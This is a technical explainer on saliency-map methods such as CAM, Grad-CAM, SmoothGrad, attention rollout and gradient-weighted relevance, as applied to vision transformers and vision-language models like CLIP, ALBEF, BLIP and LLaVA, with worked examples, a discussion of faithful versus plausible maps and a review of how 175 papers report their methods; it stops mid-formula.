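# SmoothGrad and Class Activation Mapping in Vision-Language Transformers: What Saliency Maps Show About Model Reasoning

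## How vision-language models read images and how saliency maps are computed

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces an output that depends on both, such as a caption, an answer to a question, or a score for how well the image and text match. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each region of the image by how much it mattered to one output. For example, if a model answers "red" when asked the colour of a fire hydrant, the map might highlight the hydrant or a red car parked behind it. People treat the highlighted region as a clue to where the answer came from.

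The best-known methods for computing saliency maps are class activation mapping (CAM), its gradient-based successor Grad-CAM, and the noise-averaging technique SmoothGrad. All three date from 2015 to 2017, when the standard image model was a convolutional network that sorted photographs into fixed categories. Most vision-language models instead use transformers, a design that came from language processing and treats an image rather like a sentence. Judging a saliency map of such a model requires some knowledge of how the model processes the image and how the map is computed.

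### From pixels to tokens

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, divides a modern vision-language model into a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that takes in and writes text, and a fusion mechanism that lets information pass between them. A common visual encoder is the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It starts by cutting the image into squares. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches of side $P$, gives

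$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. For a 224 by 224 pixel image and 16-pixel patches that comes to 196, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The encoder strings them out in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix, and the result is a vector of fixed length, the image token. It then adds a learned position vector to each token, since the sequence would otherwise carry no record of where a patch came from. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. The class token stands for no patch at all, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

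A saliency map built from image tokens has one score per patch. On a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel-square patches, it therefore cannot separate two things inside the same patch, even if the heatmap looks smooth after software enlarges it.

The tokens next pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in the smallest version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe and 32 in the largest. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, every token produces a query, a key and a value, which are three vectors computed from its current state. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and hands the token the weighted average of the values:

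$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query. Several of these attention operations, called heads, run in parallel with different learned weights. Information moves between patches during attention. The layer's other part, a small network called an MLP, transforms each token separately.

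Neither part overwrites the token. Each adds its result to what was there before:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

where LN is a rescaling step. A token is therefore a running total, to which every layer contributes. Researchers call this total the residual stream, a term that the teaching notes of the Bau Lab trace to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

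This design complicates saliency mapping. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that every layer of a convolutional network has locality built in. In the Vision Transformer, only the MLPs work locally, while attention connects every patch with every other from the first layer on. A token that began as a patch of sky can therefore carry information about the dog below it ten layers later, even though its position in the grid hasn't changed. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that a transformer has no single equivalent of a convolutional feature map, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to one has to choose a substitute.

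An attention weight measures how much of one token's value goes into another token's average. Many people have plotted these weights directly as saliency maps, but the weights don't show whether a token's contribution affected the output.

### Three ways of joining image and text

CLIP processes images and text separately and compares them only at the end. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each encoder produces one vector, and the model outputs the cosine similarity of the two, which is high when they point in the same direction. For each training batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, the model learns to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Radford and colleagues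 used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion image-caption combinations per batch. To classify a photograph, CLIP embeds the names or descriptions of the candidate classes as text and chooses the class with the highest similarity to the image.

CLIP is the simplest case for saliency maps because there is a single number to explain, the similarity score between the image and the text. Its image encoder never receives the text, so the image tokens are the same for any sentence. Maps for "a dog" and "a cat" on the same photograph therefore start from the same activations and differ only in the gradients that weight them.

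ALBEF and BLIP combine the image and text streams earlier, through cross-attention. This uses the formula above, but the queries come from the text tokens and the keys and values from the image tokens. Each word therefore receives a weighted average of image information, and each head has a table of weights with one row per word and one column per image token. Rearranging a row into the patch grid shows how that word's weights are distributed over the image. In ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), a 12-layer Vision Transformer encodes the image, six transformer layers encode the text, and six more layers combine them, each with cross-attention. One of the model's outputs is the probability that the image and text belong together. The ALBEF team, which included Grad-CAM's lead author, Ramprasaath Selvaraju, applied Grad-CAM to the model. They interpreted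 the maps as evidence that it had learned to locate objects, attributes and relationships without any training on locations, which is a strong conclusion to draw from heatmaps.

BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) has a cross-attention layer in every block of its text transformer, between the self-attention and feed-forward layers. The same network can run in three modes. Without cross-attention, it encodes image and text separately, much as CLIP does. As an encoder with cross-attention, it processes a whole sentence and classifies whether it matches the image. As a decoder, it generates text one token at a time, and each token receives information only from the tokens before it. The team pre-trained BLIP on 224-pixel images and fine-tuned it at 384 pixels, so with 16-pixel patches the grid of image tokens grows from 14 by 14 to 24 by 24.

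The third design drops the separate meeting place and puts the image straight into the input of a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA this way out of two existing parts, CLIP's image encoder and the open language model Vicuna. The encoder turns the image into a grid of patch features $Z_v$. A learned matrix $W$ converts each of them into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors:

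$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

From that point the language model processes image tokens and word tokens in one sequence. It writes its answer token by token, and the probability of the full answer is a product over the tokens $x_i$:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$ on 595,000 captioned images, then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout. The language model cannot use any detail that CLIP's encoder fails to put into its patch features. The successor, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes LLaVA-1.5 as using a version of the CLIP encoder that divides 336-pixel images into 14-pixel patches,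 which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens.

Two features of this design complicate saliency maps. First, later tokens in the language model cannot influence earlier ones. When the image comes before the question, one of the two orders Liu and colleagues used in training, the question therefore cannot influence the image tokens. The question and answer tokens have to draw the relevant information from the image tokens, which can happen at any layer. Second, there is no single score to explain, because the model computes a new set of logits (raw scores before they become probabilities) for each token it writes, with one logit for each entry in its vocabulary. A saliency map for the answer is undefined until one chooses which of these logits to use.

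The methods below all need the model's internal activations or its gradients. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model has access to neither, so these maps have to be computed on open models or by a model's developers.

### Class activation mapping

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In one type of network, global average pooling reduces each feature map from the last convolutional layer to one number, and a single linear layer turns those numbers into class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) noticed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that this design makes it very easy to trace a class score back to places in the image.

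Write $f_k(p)$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at grid location $p$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a plain sum, which differs from an average only by a constant. The logit for class $c$ is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_p f_k(p) = \sum_p \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p)$$

The second form merely swaps the order of the two sums, and the whole method lies in that swap. The inner part,

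$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p),$$

is a score for each location, and these scores add up to the logit exactly (Zhou and colleagues set the constant bias term to zero, which hardly affected accuracy). $M_c$ is the class activation map. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, it becomes the heatmap. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" lit up the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

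To use class activation mapping, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers from well-known networks such as AlexNet and VGGnet and retrain them, which lowered classification accuracy by one or two per cent in most cases. The retrained networks could then locate objects without having trained on bounding boxes. To test this, the researchers drew a box around the largest connected region where the map exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum, and compared it with boxes that people had drawn. The error on the ImageNet localisation test was 42.9 per cent, which fell to 37.1 per cent with some tuning of how to pick the boxes. A version of AlexNet that had trained on human-drawn boxes had an error of 34.2 per cent.

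CAM is exact only at the last convolutional layer, where the cells' scores add up to the logit. Each cell's activation depends on a wide area of pixels, but CAM maps cells to pixels simply by enlarging the grid, which assumes that a cell's content came from the part of the image directly beneath it.

### Grad-CAM, with a worked example

Most networks have no single weight linking a feature map to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a substitute in the gradient, which measures how much the logit would change for a very small change in an activation. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $y^c$ for the logit of class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of cells, the weight of a feature map is the average of its gradients:

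$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by a ReLU.

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the class's score, reasoning that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

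On a network of the CAM type the two methods agree. If the logit is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps, its gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell, and so is the average. The paper states that $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$, which is true up to the factor $1/Z$, and the factor vanishes as soon as one rescales the map for display. (CAM as its inventors published it has no ReLU, so the agreement holds for the sum inside the brackets.)

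A tiny case shows what the arithmetic does. Take a layer with two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\ \alpha_1 = 0.5 \qquad\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\ \alpha_2 = -1$$

The pattern of feature map 1 occurs in the top-left corner and counts in favour of the class. The pattern of feature map 2 fills the right-hand column and counts against it. The weighted sum and the final map are

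$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the top-left cell remains. On a 224-pixel photograph, it would appear as a patch of warm color over roughly a quarter of the picture, with cool colors elsewhere.

In the final map, the bottom-left cell, which had no evidence either way, looks the same as the right-hand column, which had evidence against the class. In a CAM-type network with output weights of 0.5 and −1, the logit would be 2 − 2 + 0 − 2 = −2, so the evidence as a whole is against the class, but the viewer sees only one bright corner. Averaging the gradients also hides information, because a weight of 0.5 can come from a gradient of 0.5 in all four cells or from −1 in the top-left cell and 1 in the other three.

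Selvaraju and colleagues partly recover the lost negative values by flipping the sign of the gradients, so that the same method highlights the regions that count against a class. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the map highlights the right-hand column instead. They call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing the content of those regions should make the model more confident in the class.

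Grad-CAM was appealing because $y^c$ can be any differentiable quantity, not just the logit of an image class. Selvaraju and colleagues used the log-probability of a whole caption for captioning, and the score of one of about a thousand possible answers for question answering. Their question-answering models paired a convolutional image network with a pre-transformer language network, but the formula also works for a transformer, provided one can say what $A^k$ is.

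### SmoothGrad and Smooth Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid deep inside the network. An older approach differentiates the class score with respect to the pixels themselves:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A gradient saliency map gives a value for every pixel and tends to look like static. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations: the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or the gradient may vary sharply with tiny changes to the image in a way that means very little. To support the second, they moved an image step by step towards a slightly noisy copy of itself. The two images were indistinguishable to a human and the network classified every step correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel varied widely along the way.

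Their remedy is to average. One makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps looked best when the noise was 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed little. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so computation grows in proportion to the number of copies. SmoothGrad can be applied to any gradient-based map, which is why it is combined with so many other methods.

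The SmoothGrad paper is unusually frank about how much a heatmap's appearance depends on display choices. It caps the top one per cent of gradient values because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the map almost entirely black. For photographs, it uses absolute values because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which sharpens the map, but that sharpness may come from the photograph itself. Multiplying also makes black objects invisible when black is encoded as zero.

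Smooth Grad-CAM++ brings the two lines together. Its parent, *Grad-CAM++* (2017), set out to mend a particular fault: when several objects of the same class appear in one image, Grad-CAM fails to localise them properly. It replaces the plain average of gradients with a weighted sum in which every location has its own coefficient. Let $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ be the first, second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the activation at location $(i,j)$ of feature map $k$. Then

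$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\text{ReLU}(D_1), \qquad \alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{D_2}{2D_2 + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\, D_3}$$

Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Grad-CAM++*, compute these derivatives for $n$ noisy copies of the image and put the averages, here with a bar, in their place:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\text{ReLU}(\bar{D}_1), \qquad \alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\bar{D}_2}{2\bar{D}_2 + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\, \bar{D}_3}$$

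The final map is again the ReLU of the weighted sum of feature maps. The paper's printed formula has $\bar{D}_1$ in the numerator of $\alpha$, where Grad-CAM++ has the second derivative. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes the method as Grad-CAM++ with averaged derivatives and no other changes.

There is little evidence for Smooth Grad-CAM++. Omeiza and colleagues show maps for a few photographs, each made with five noisy copies, and observe that the new maps cover more of a water bird's legs and more of a dog than the older ones do, but they report no measurements. They also suggest varying the number of copies and the noise level until "a satisfactory visual map" appears. A user who does this is tuning the map to match an expectation about which parts of the image the model should have used.

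### Faithful maps and plausible maps

In the literature, a saliency map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depended on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person would expect the model to look at. A map can easily have one quality without the other.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye because no ground truth exists for such maps. One of their two criteria was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights should fall on the object and not on the background. This is a fair test for a network that recognises objects by their outlines, but if a network recognises boats by the water around them, the test would penalise a faithful map for highlighting the water. Visual coherence measures plausibility, and it can also serve as a measure of faithfulness only if one already knows that the model works as people do.

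Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM for both faithfulness and plausibility. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of an image one at a time, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared the results with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation over 2,510 images was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions in the same order and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. CAM reached 0.208, and guided backpropagation, a pixel method that produces sharper-looking maps, reached 0.168. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the most faithful of the three, which the figures support, although 0.254 is still weak agreement. To test plausibility, they compared Grad-CAM maps from a question-answering model with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The correlation over 1,374 question-image pairs was only 0.136. The model may have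 used different regions from people, or the maps may have shown the wrong regions, and this comparison can't show which.

The Grad-CAM paper describes a photograph of a cat and a dog that was altered, invisibly to the eye, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about one in 10<sup>20</sup>. The Grad-CAM map for the dog still highlighted the dog. The paper presents this as robustness, but it also shows that a map can look convincing for an answer the network had all but ruled out. Like the bright corner in the 2 by 2 example, the map shows where the evidence for a class would be, but not whether that evidence carried any weight in the decision.

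### Three claims a map can stand for

People usually publish saliency maps to support claims about a model, and those claims vary widely in strength. The fire hydrant from the opening comes from the Grad-CAM paper. It was red with a yellow cap, and the question was what colour it was. For the answer "red", the map was brightest on the red lower part. For "yellow", it was brightest on the cap, and for "yellow and red" it covered the whole hydrant.

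The most modest reading is that this region affected the output, meaning that the score for "red" would have been different if the lower part of the hydrant had been different. Even this goes beyond the formula, because a gradient describes the response to a vanishingly small change, and painting the hydrant green is a large one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify all gradient-based maps as associational and argue that they become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state and that are even more rarely met. The direct way to check for a causal effect is to intervene by changing the image or an internal activation and measuring what happens to the output. Selvaraju and colleagues did something close to this in another experiment. Their maps suggested that a network trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. In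 its training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Retraining provided most of the evidence that the network relied on these features. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a balanced test rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

A stronger reading, that the map shows what information the model extracted from the highlighted region, is harder to support. A highlight on the hydrant is equally compatible with a model that registered the colour red and one that registered the hydrant's shape and answered "red" because most hydrants in its training data were red. The map's shift from the red part to the yellow cap is evidence against the second explanation, but this is a single picture, and the experimenters imposed two of the three answers. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral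 thesis on explaining large vision models, writes that such maps reveal where a model focuses but leave open what it perceives.

A saliency map does not show how a model reasoned from what it read, because it has only one number per region and does not record the order of steps or the relations between regions. Suppose a model is asked whether a hydrant is the same colour as the car behind it, and the map highlights both. The model may have extracted the two colours and compared them, or it may have extracted both and then answered "yes" because that is the more common answer to questions of that form. The map fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires other methods, such as swapping the internal activations that carry the car's colour and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

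## Applying Grad-CAM to transformers

Computing a Grad-CAM map requires choosing which grid of activations to use as $A^k$ in the formula. In a convolutional network, this is normally the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. A transformer layer produces several arrays, none of them laid out like a feature map, and nearly any of them can serve as $A^k$. "Grad-CAM on a transformer" therefore refers to a family of methods, and two of them can produce very different maps for the same image.

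### Where the feature map can come from

Wall and colleagues distinguish six possible sources within a single transformer layer. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16, the 12-layer Vision Transformer with 16-pixel patches. It has 197 tokens (196 patches and the class token) of 768 numbers each, and 12 attention heads that work with 64 numbers each.

| Source | Size | What one row holds |
|---|---|---|
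| Normalised tokens before attention | 197 × 768 | A token, rescaled, before this layer mixes in anything from other tokens |
| Attention matrix (one per head) | 197 × 197 | The weights one token gives to all tokens |
| Head output (one per head) | 197 × 64 | The weighted average of values that one token received |
| Normalised tokens before the MLP | 197 × 768 | A token after attention, rescaled |
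| MLP output | 197 × 768 | What the MLP adds to a token |
| Residual stream at the end of the layer | 197 × 768 | A token's running total |

The tables with 768 columns come closest to Grad-CAM's original setting. One drops the class token, treats each column as a channel and arranges the remaining 196 rows in a 14 by 14 grid. A common choice of table, used in the pytorch-grad-cam library, is the normalised tokens before attention. In an attention matrix, the rows and columns both stand for tokens, so one usually keeps only the class token's row, which has one weight per patch, and treats the 12 heads as channels.

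Arranging the values in a grid is easy because the model orders its patches row by row. But attention mixes information between patches, so the heatmap may highlight a token's original patch even when much of the token's content came from other patches.

### Whose gradients, and why some maps go blank

The next choice concerns the weights. Write $F_{ik}$ for channel $k$ of token $i$ in the chosen table, with the class token as token 1, and $N$ for the number of tokens. The direct translation of Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the patches:

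$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{ik}}$$

The alternative takes the gradient at the class token alone, $\alpha_k = \partial y/\partial F_{1k}$, and applies the resulting weights to the patch tokens. This assumes that a channel means the same thing in the class token as in a patch token, which training does not guarantee.

Averaging over patches fails at the end of the last layer. A standard Vision Transformer passes only the class token to its classifier, so changing a patch token at that point does not affect the output. Every gradient in the sum is therefore zero, which makes every $\alpha_k$ zero and the map blank. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) encountered this problem in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* when they needed a Grad-CAM baseline. The last layer's head outputs, its MLP output and the normalised tokens before its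 MLP have the same problem, because tokens no longer exchange information after the final attention step. The normalised tokens before that step do not, because the class token still attends to them.

Class-token gradients avoid the blank map because they give nonzero weights. But using them at the end of the last layer is worrying, because the method multiplies these weights by patch tokens that the classifier never received. Replacing all 196 patch tokens with random numbers would completely change the heatmap without changing the prediction.

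The heads also have to be merged, and the result depends on whether this happens before or after the ReLU. Suppose the weighted sum at patch P is 3 in one head and −2 in another, while at patch Q it is 1 in both. Adding the heads and then applying the ReLU gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 2. Applying the ReLU first gives P a score of 3 and Q a score of 2, which reverses their ranking. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, mention other options, such as taking the maximum or minimum across heads. They object to plain averaging because heads with low-contrast maps dilute those with strong signals.

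Six sources with two kinds of weights, plus the raw attention of the class token, make 13 maps per layer. That comes to 156 over 12 layers, and different ways of merging the attention heads would add more. Wall and colleagues, who put the number of plausible maps at "well over 100", drew them for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more convincing than those from the last. The team offers this single photograph as an illustration, not a benchmark, but it is enough to show that the method's name doesn't determine the map. A researcher who tries a few settings and keeps the best-looking heatmap can end up with a dog-shaped one without meaning to deceive anyone.

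### What 175 papers reported

The differences between versions would matter little if papers stated which one they used. To check whether they do, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers from 2021 onward that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the open-access archive of the major computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings or the journal *IEEE Access*, which left about 550. They screened these by hand and read all 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer.

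Of the 175 papers, 101 (58 per cent) cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods made for convolutional networks. Another 13 cited nothing for the method, and 17 cited only pytorch-grad-cam, which provides working code but no argument for why the method suits a transformer. Another 18 cited a paper that contains a transformer version but did not state that they had used it. The remaining 26 (15 per cent) either justified their adaptation or explicitly built on work that did.

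Even the 26 are weaker than the total suggests. Half introduced or described their own version, and five of those 13 versions don't identify exactly which activations they use. Of the other 13, eight borrowed theirs from ALBEF, three from Chefer and colleagues, and one each from the segmentation method CLIP-ES and the question-answering system Plug-and-Play VQA.

Of the 175 papers, 54 studied vision-language models. These models offer more options, because the map can come from the image encoder or from cross-attention, and the score can be a similarity, a match or an answer. Most of the 175 papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations, but 23 built them into a working system, for example to propose the outline of an object. In those 23, an unreported choice can affect the system's results as well as the paper's figures.

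The percentages describe three collections of papers, and the whole field may look different. The search left out preprints, most workshops and the specialist journals where, say, radiologists publish, and it covered only the first months of 2026. The definitions were broad. Score-CAM, which weights its feature maps by output scores, counted as a relative of Grad-CAM, and hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks counted as vision transformers. Where a paper was vague, the team had to infer what its authors had done, and some of those authors may well have had a precise procedure in their code. At least one verdict is too harsh. Wall and colleagues fault the Grad-CAM baseline of Chefer and colleagues for leaving the attention tensor and the treatment of heads unspecified, but the appendix of that paper gives both: the class token's row of the last attention matrix, with the heads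 as channels. (They are right that the justification was thin. The paper calls it "the best way we found".)

The audit also measured only how well papers describe their maps, not whether the maps are faithful to the model, and even a fully specified map can be unfaithful.

### Cross-attention maps for single words

Other papers in the audit borrowed ALBEF's version most often. It uses the model's cross-attention layers. The output of a cross-attention step has one row per word, so it cannot be rearranged into an image. Within the step, only the normalised image tokens that go in and the attention matrix keep the patch layout. The attention matrix has the advantage of giving each word its own map.

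Let $A^{(h)}_{ji}$ be the weight that word $j$ gives to patch $i$ in head $h$, and let $y$ be the model's score for whether text and image match. A common way to compute the relevance of patch $i$ to word $j$ is

$$r_j(i) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(h)}_{ji}}\right)A^{(h)}_{ji}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. Adding or averaging over the words gives one map for the whole sentence.

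It is worth seeing why the gradient helps. In one head, word $j$ receives $\sum_i A_{ji}v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value vector of patch $i$. If $g_j$ is the gradient of $y$ with respect to what the word receives, the chain rule gives $\partial y/\partial A_{ji} = g_j \cdot v_i$. Multiplying by the attention weight then gives

$$A_{ji}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ji}} = g_j \cdot (A_{ji}v_i),$$

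which estimates how much the material that word $j$ took from patch $i$ contributed to the score. A patch with a large attention weight but a useless value vector gets a score near zero. Raw attention maps lack exactly this correction. The estimate is still only valid for small changes, and it treats each attention weight as free to move by itself, although the weights in a row must add up to one.

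This procedure multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, while the one in the previous section averages the gradients before multiplying. Papers call both Grad-CAM, but their results can differ. For example, if a word's attention weights on two patches in one head are 0.6 and 0.2, with gradients of 1 and −1, multiplying entry by entry and setting negative values to zero scores the patches 0.6 and 0. Averaging the gradients first gives the head a weight of zero and a blank map.

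In ALBEF, Li and colleagues compared two maps from the same architecture. One used self-attention in the last layer of the image encoder, with gradients of the similarity between the separate image and text vectors. The other used cross-attention in the third of the six layers that combine image and text, with gradients of the matching score. They used each map to choose among candidate boxes for phrases such as "green shirt". On the validation images, the cross-attention map scored 58.5 per cent and the self-attention map 51.6 per cent. The paper describes the third layer as specialised in grounding, or linking words to places. Choosing a layer for that reason favours maps that fall on the named object and leaves out what the model does with the information in the next three layers.

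The choice of layer also matters for BLIP. Wall and colleagues computed a map for every word in every cross-attention layer of a BLIP model that judges whether a caption fits an image. Intermediate layers tended to give compact maps, while in later layers the maps for ordinary words grew diffuse or vanished. As with the blank maps above, this happens because the matching score comes from the text's own class token, so the other words have little or no influence on it in the last layers. Taking the head weights from the class token's gradients and applying them to the chosen word's attention restores the map, but in the last layer it again shows attention values that had no effect on the score.

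Researchers often present such maps as evidence that a model has learned what individual words refer to. *Refined Vision-Language Modeling for Fine-grained Multi-modal Pre-training* (2023) pairs an image of a clock on an outdoor post with the caption "an alarm with roman numerals", then replaces "roman" with "arabic". The map for "roman" fell on the numerals and the map for "arabic" did not. Swapping a word while keeping the image fixed is a good control, and more papers should use it. For another image, the paper reports that the maps for "one" and "two" highlighted the correct number of regions on the giraffes. This is much weaker evidence, because a model that located the two giraffes without counting them would also produce two bright spots.

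A cross-attention map shows only which patches raised the matching score through one word in one layer. It doesn't show information that had already moved between patches in the image encoder, or that reached the score through another word.

### Following attention through all the layers

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 as a way to combine all the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to account for the part of a token that the residual connection carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

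$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}A^{(l,h)}, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Here layer 1 is nearest the image and layer $L$ is nearest the output. The product sums the contributions of every path through the network. If patch B gets 0.4 of its update from patch A in the first layer, and the class token gets 0.5 of its update from B in the second, that path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to A's score. The heatmap is the class token's row of the product, excluding the token's entry for itself.

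The formula for rollout does not include an output score, so the map is the same for "dog" and "cat". Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout also does not distinguish contributions in favour of an answer from contributions against it, and in their comparisons it often highlighted irrelevant tokens. At best, rollout shows which patches could have influenced the class token through attention, not whether they influenced the prediction.

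Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, kept the idea of following paths and replaced the attention weights with gradient-weighted ones:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h\left(\nabla A^{(h)}\odot A^{(h)}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

$\nabla A^{(h)}$ is the gradient of the chosen score with respect to the attention matrix, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, because each token initially contains only its own information, and the rule updates it layer by layer. Their 2020 method used relevance scores propagated backwards through the whole network instead of the attention weights inside the bracket. Propagating these scores requires a custom version of every layer, and dropping this step made little difference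 in their tests on models that use only self-attention.

A model with cross-attention needs separate bookkeeping for how words depend on words ($R^{tt}$), patches on patches ($R^{ii}$) and words on patches ($R^{ti}$), plus a fourth matrix if patches also collect information from words. $R^{ti}$ starts at zero, since no word has received anything from the image yet. When the words attend to the patches, the rule is

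$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\,\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}$$

The factors on either side of $\bar{A}$ account for earlier mixing, since a word token may already contain information from other words, and a patch token from other patches. The bars on these factors mean that the earlier mixing is rescaled to count as much as the token's own content. The image map is the class token's row of $R^{ti}$. If image and text share one sequence, a single matrix is enough, but for a model that generates its answer, one must still choose which generated token to explain.

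Unlike rollout, these maps depend on which output is being explained. In images with two objects, the 2020 version gave a different map for each class, while rollout, raw attention and older relevance methods gave nearly the same map for both. The 2021 version also did better than rollout and the Grad-CAM baseline in removal tests reported in the paper that introduced it.

The method's derivation is weaker than its results. It sets negative contributions to zero before averaging across heads, so if one head contributes 0.3 and another −0.3, the average is 0.15, although the two should cancel. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for failing to let opposing contributions cancel, but their own rule has the same problem because it discards the negative ones. The gradient at an early layer also already includes the effect of every later layer, so multiplying by the later layers' matrices counts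 that effect again. The numbers in the map are therefore not shares of the output score. Chefer and colleagues openly say that they aimed for good performance on accepted benchmarks. Their map shows only roughly which patches contributed to the chosen score along routes that tended to raise it.

### Maps for CLIP's similarity score

Since CLIP has no cross-attention, its maps have to come from the image encoder. CLIP-ES applies the Grad-CAM formula to the normalised tokens before attention in the encoder's last layer, the one place in that layer where patch-averaged gradients survive. Its main change is to the score. It computes the similarity $Y$ between the image and several class names, and differentiates the softmax over all of them instead of the similarity to one. With only two names, "dog" and "cat", the gradient works out as

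$$\frac{\partial s^{\text{dog}}}{\partial A} = s^{\text{dog}}\,(1-s^{\text{dog}})\left(\frac{\partial Y^{\text{dog}}}{\partial A}-\frac{\partial Y^{\text{cat}}}{\partial A}\right)$$

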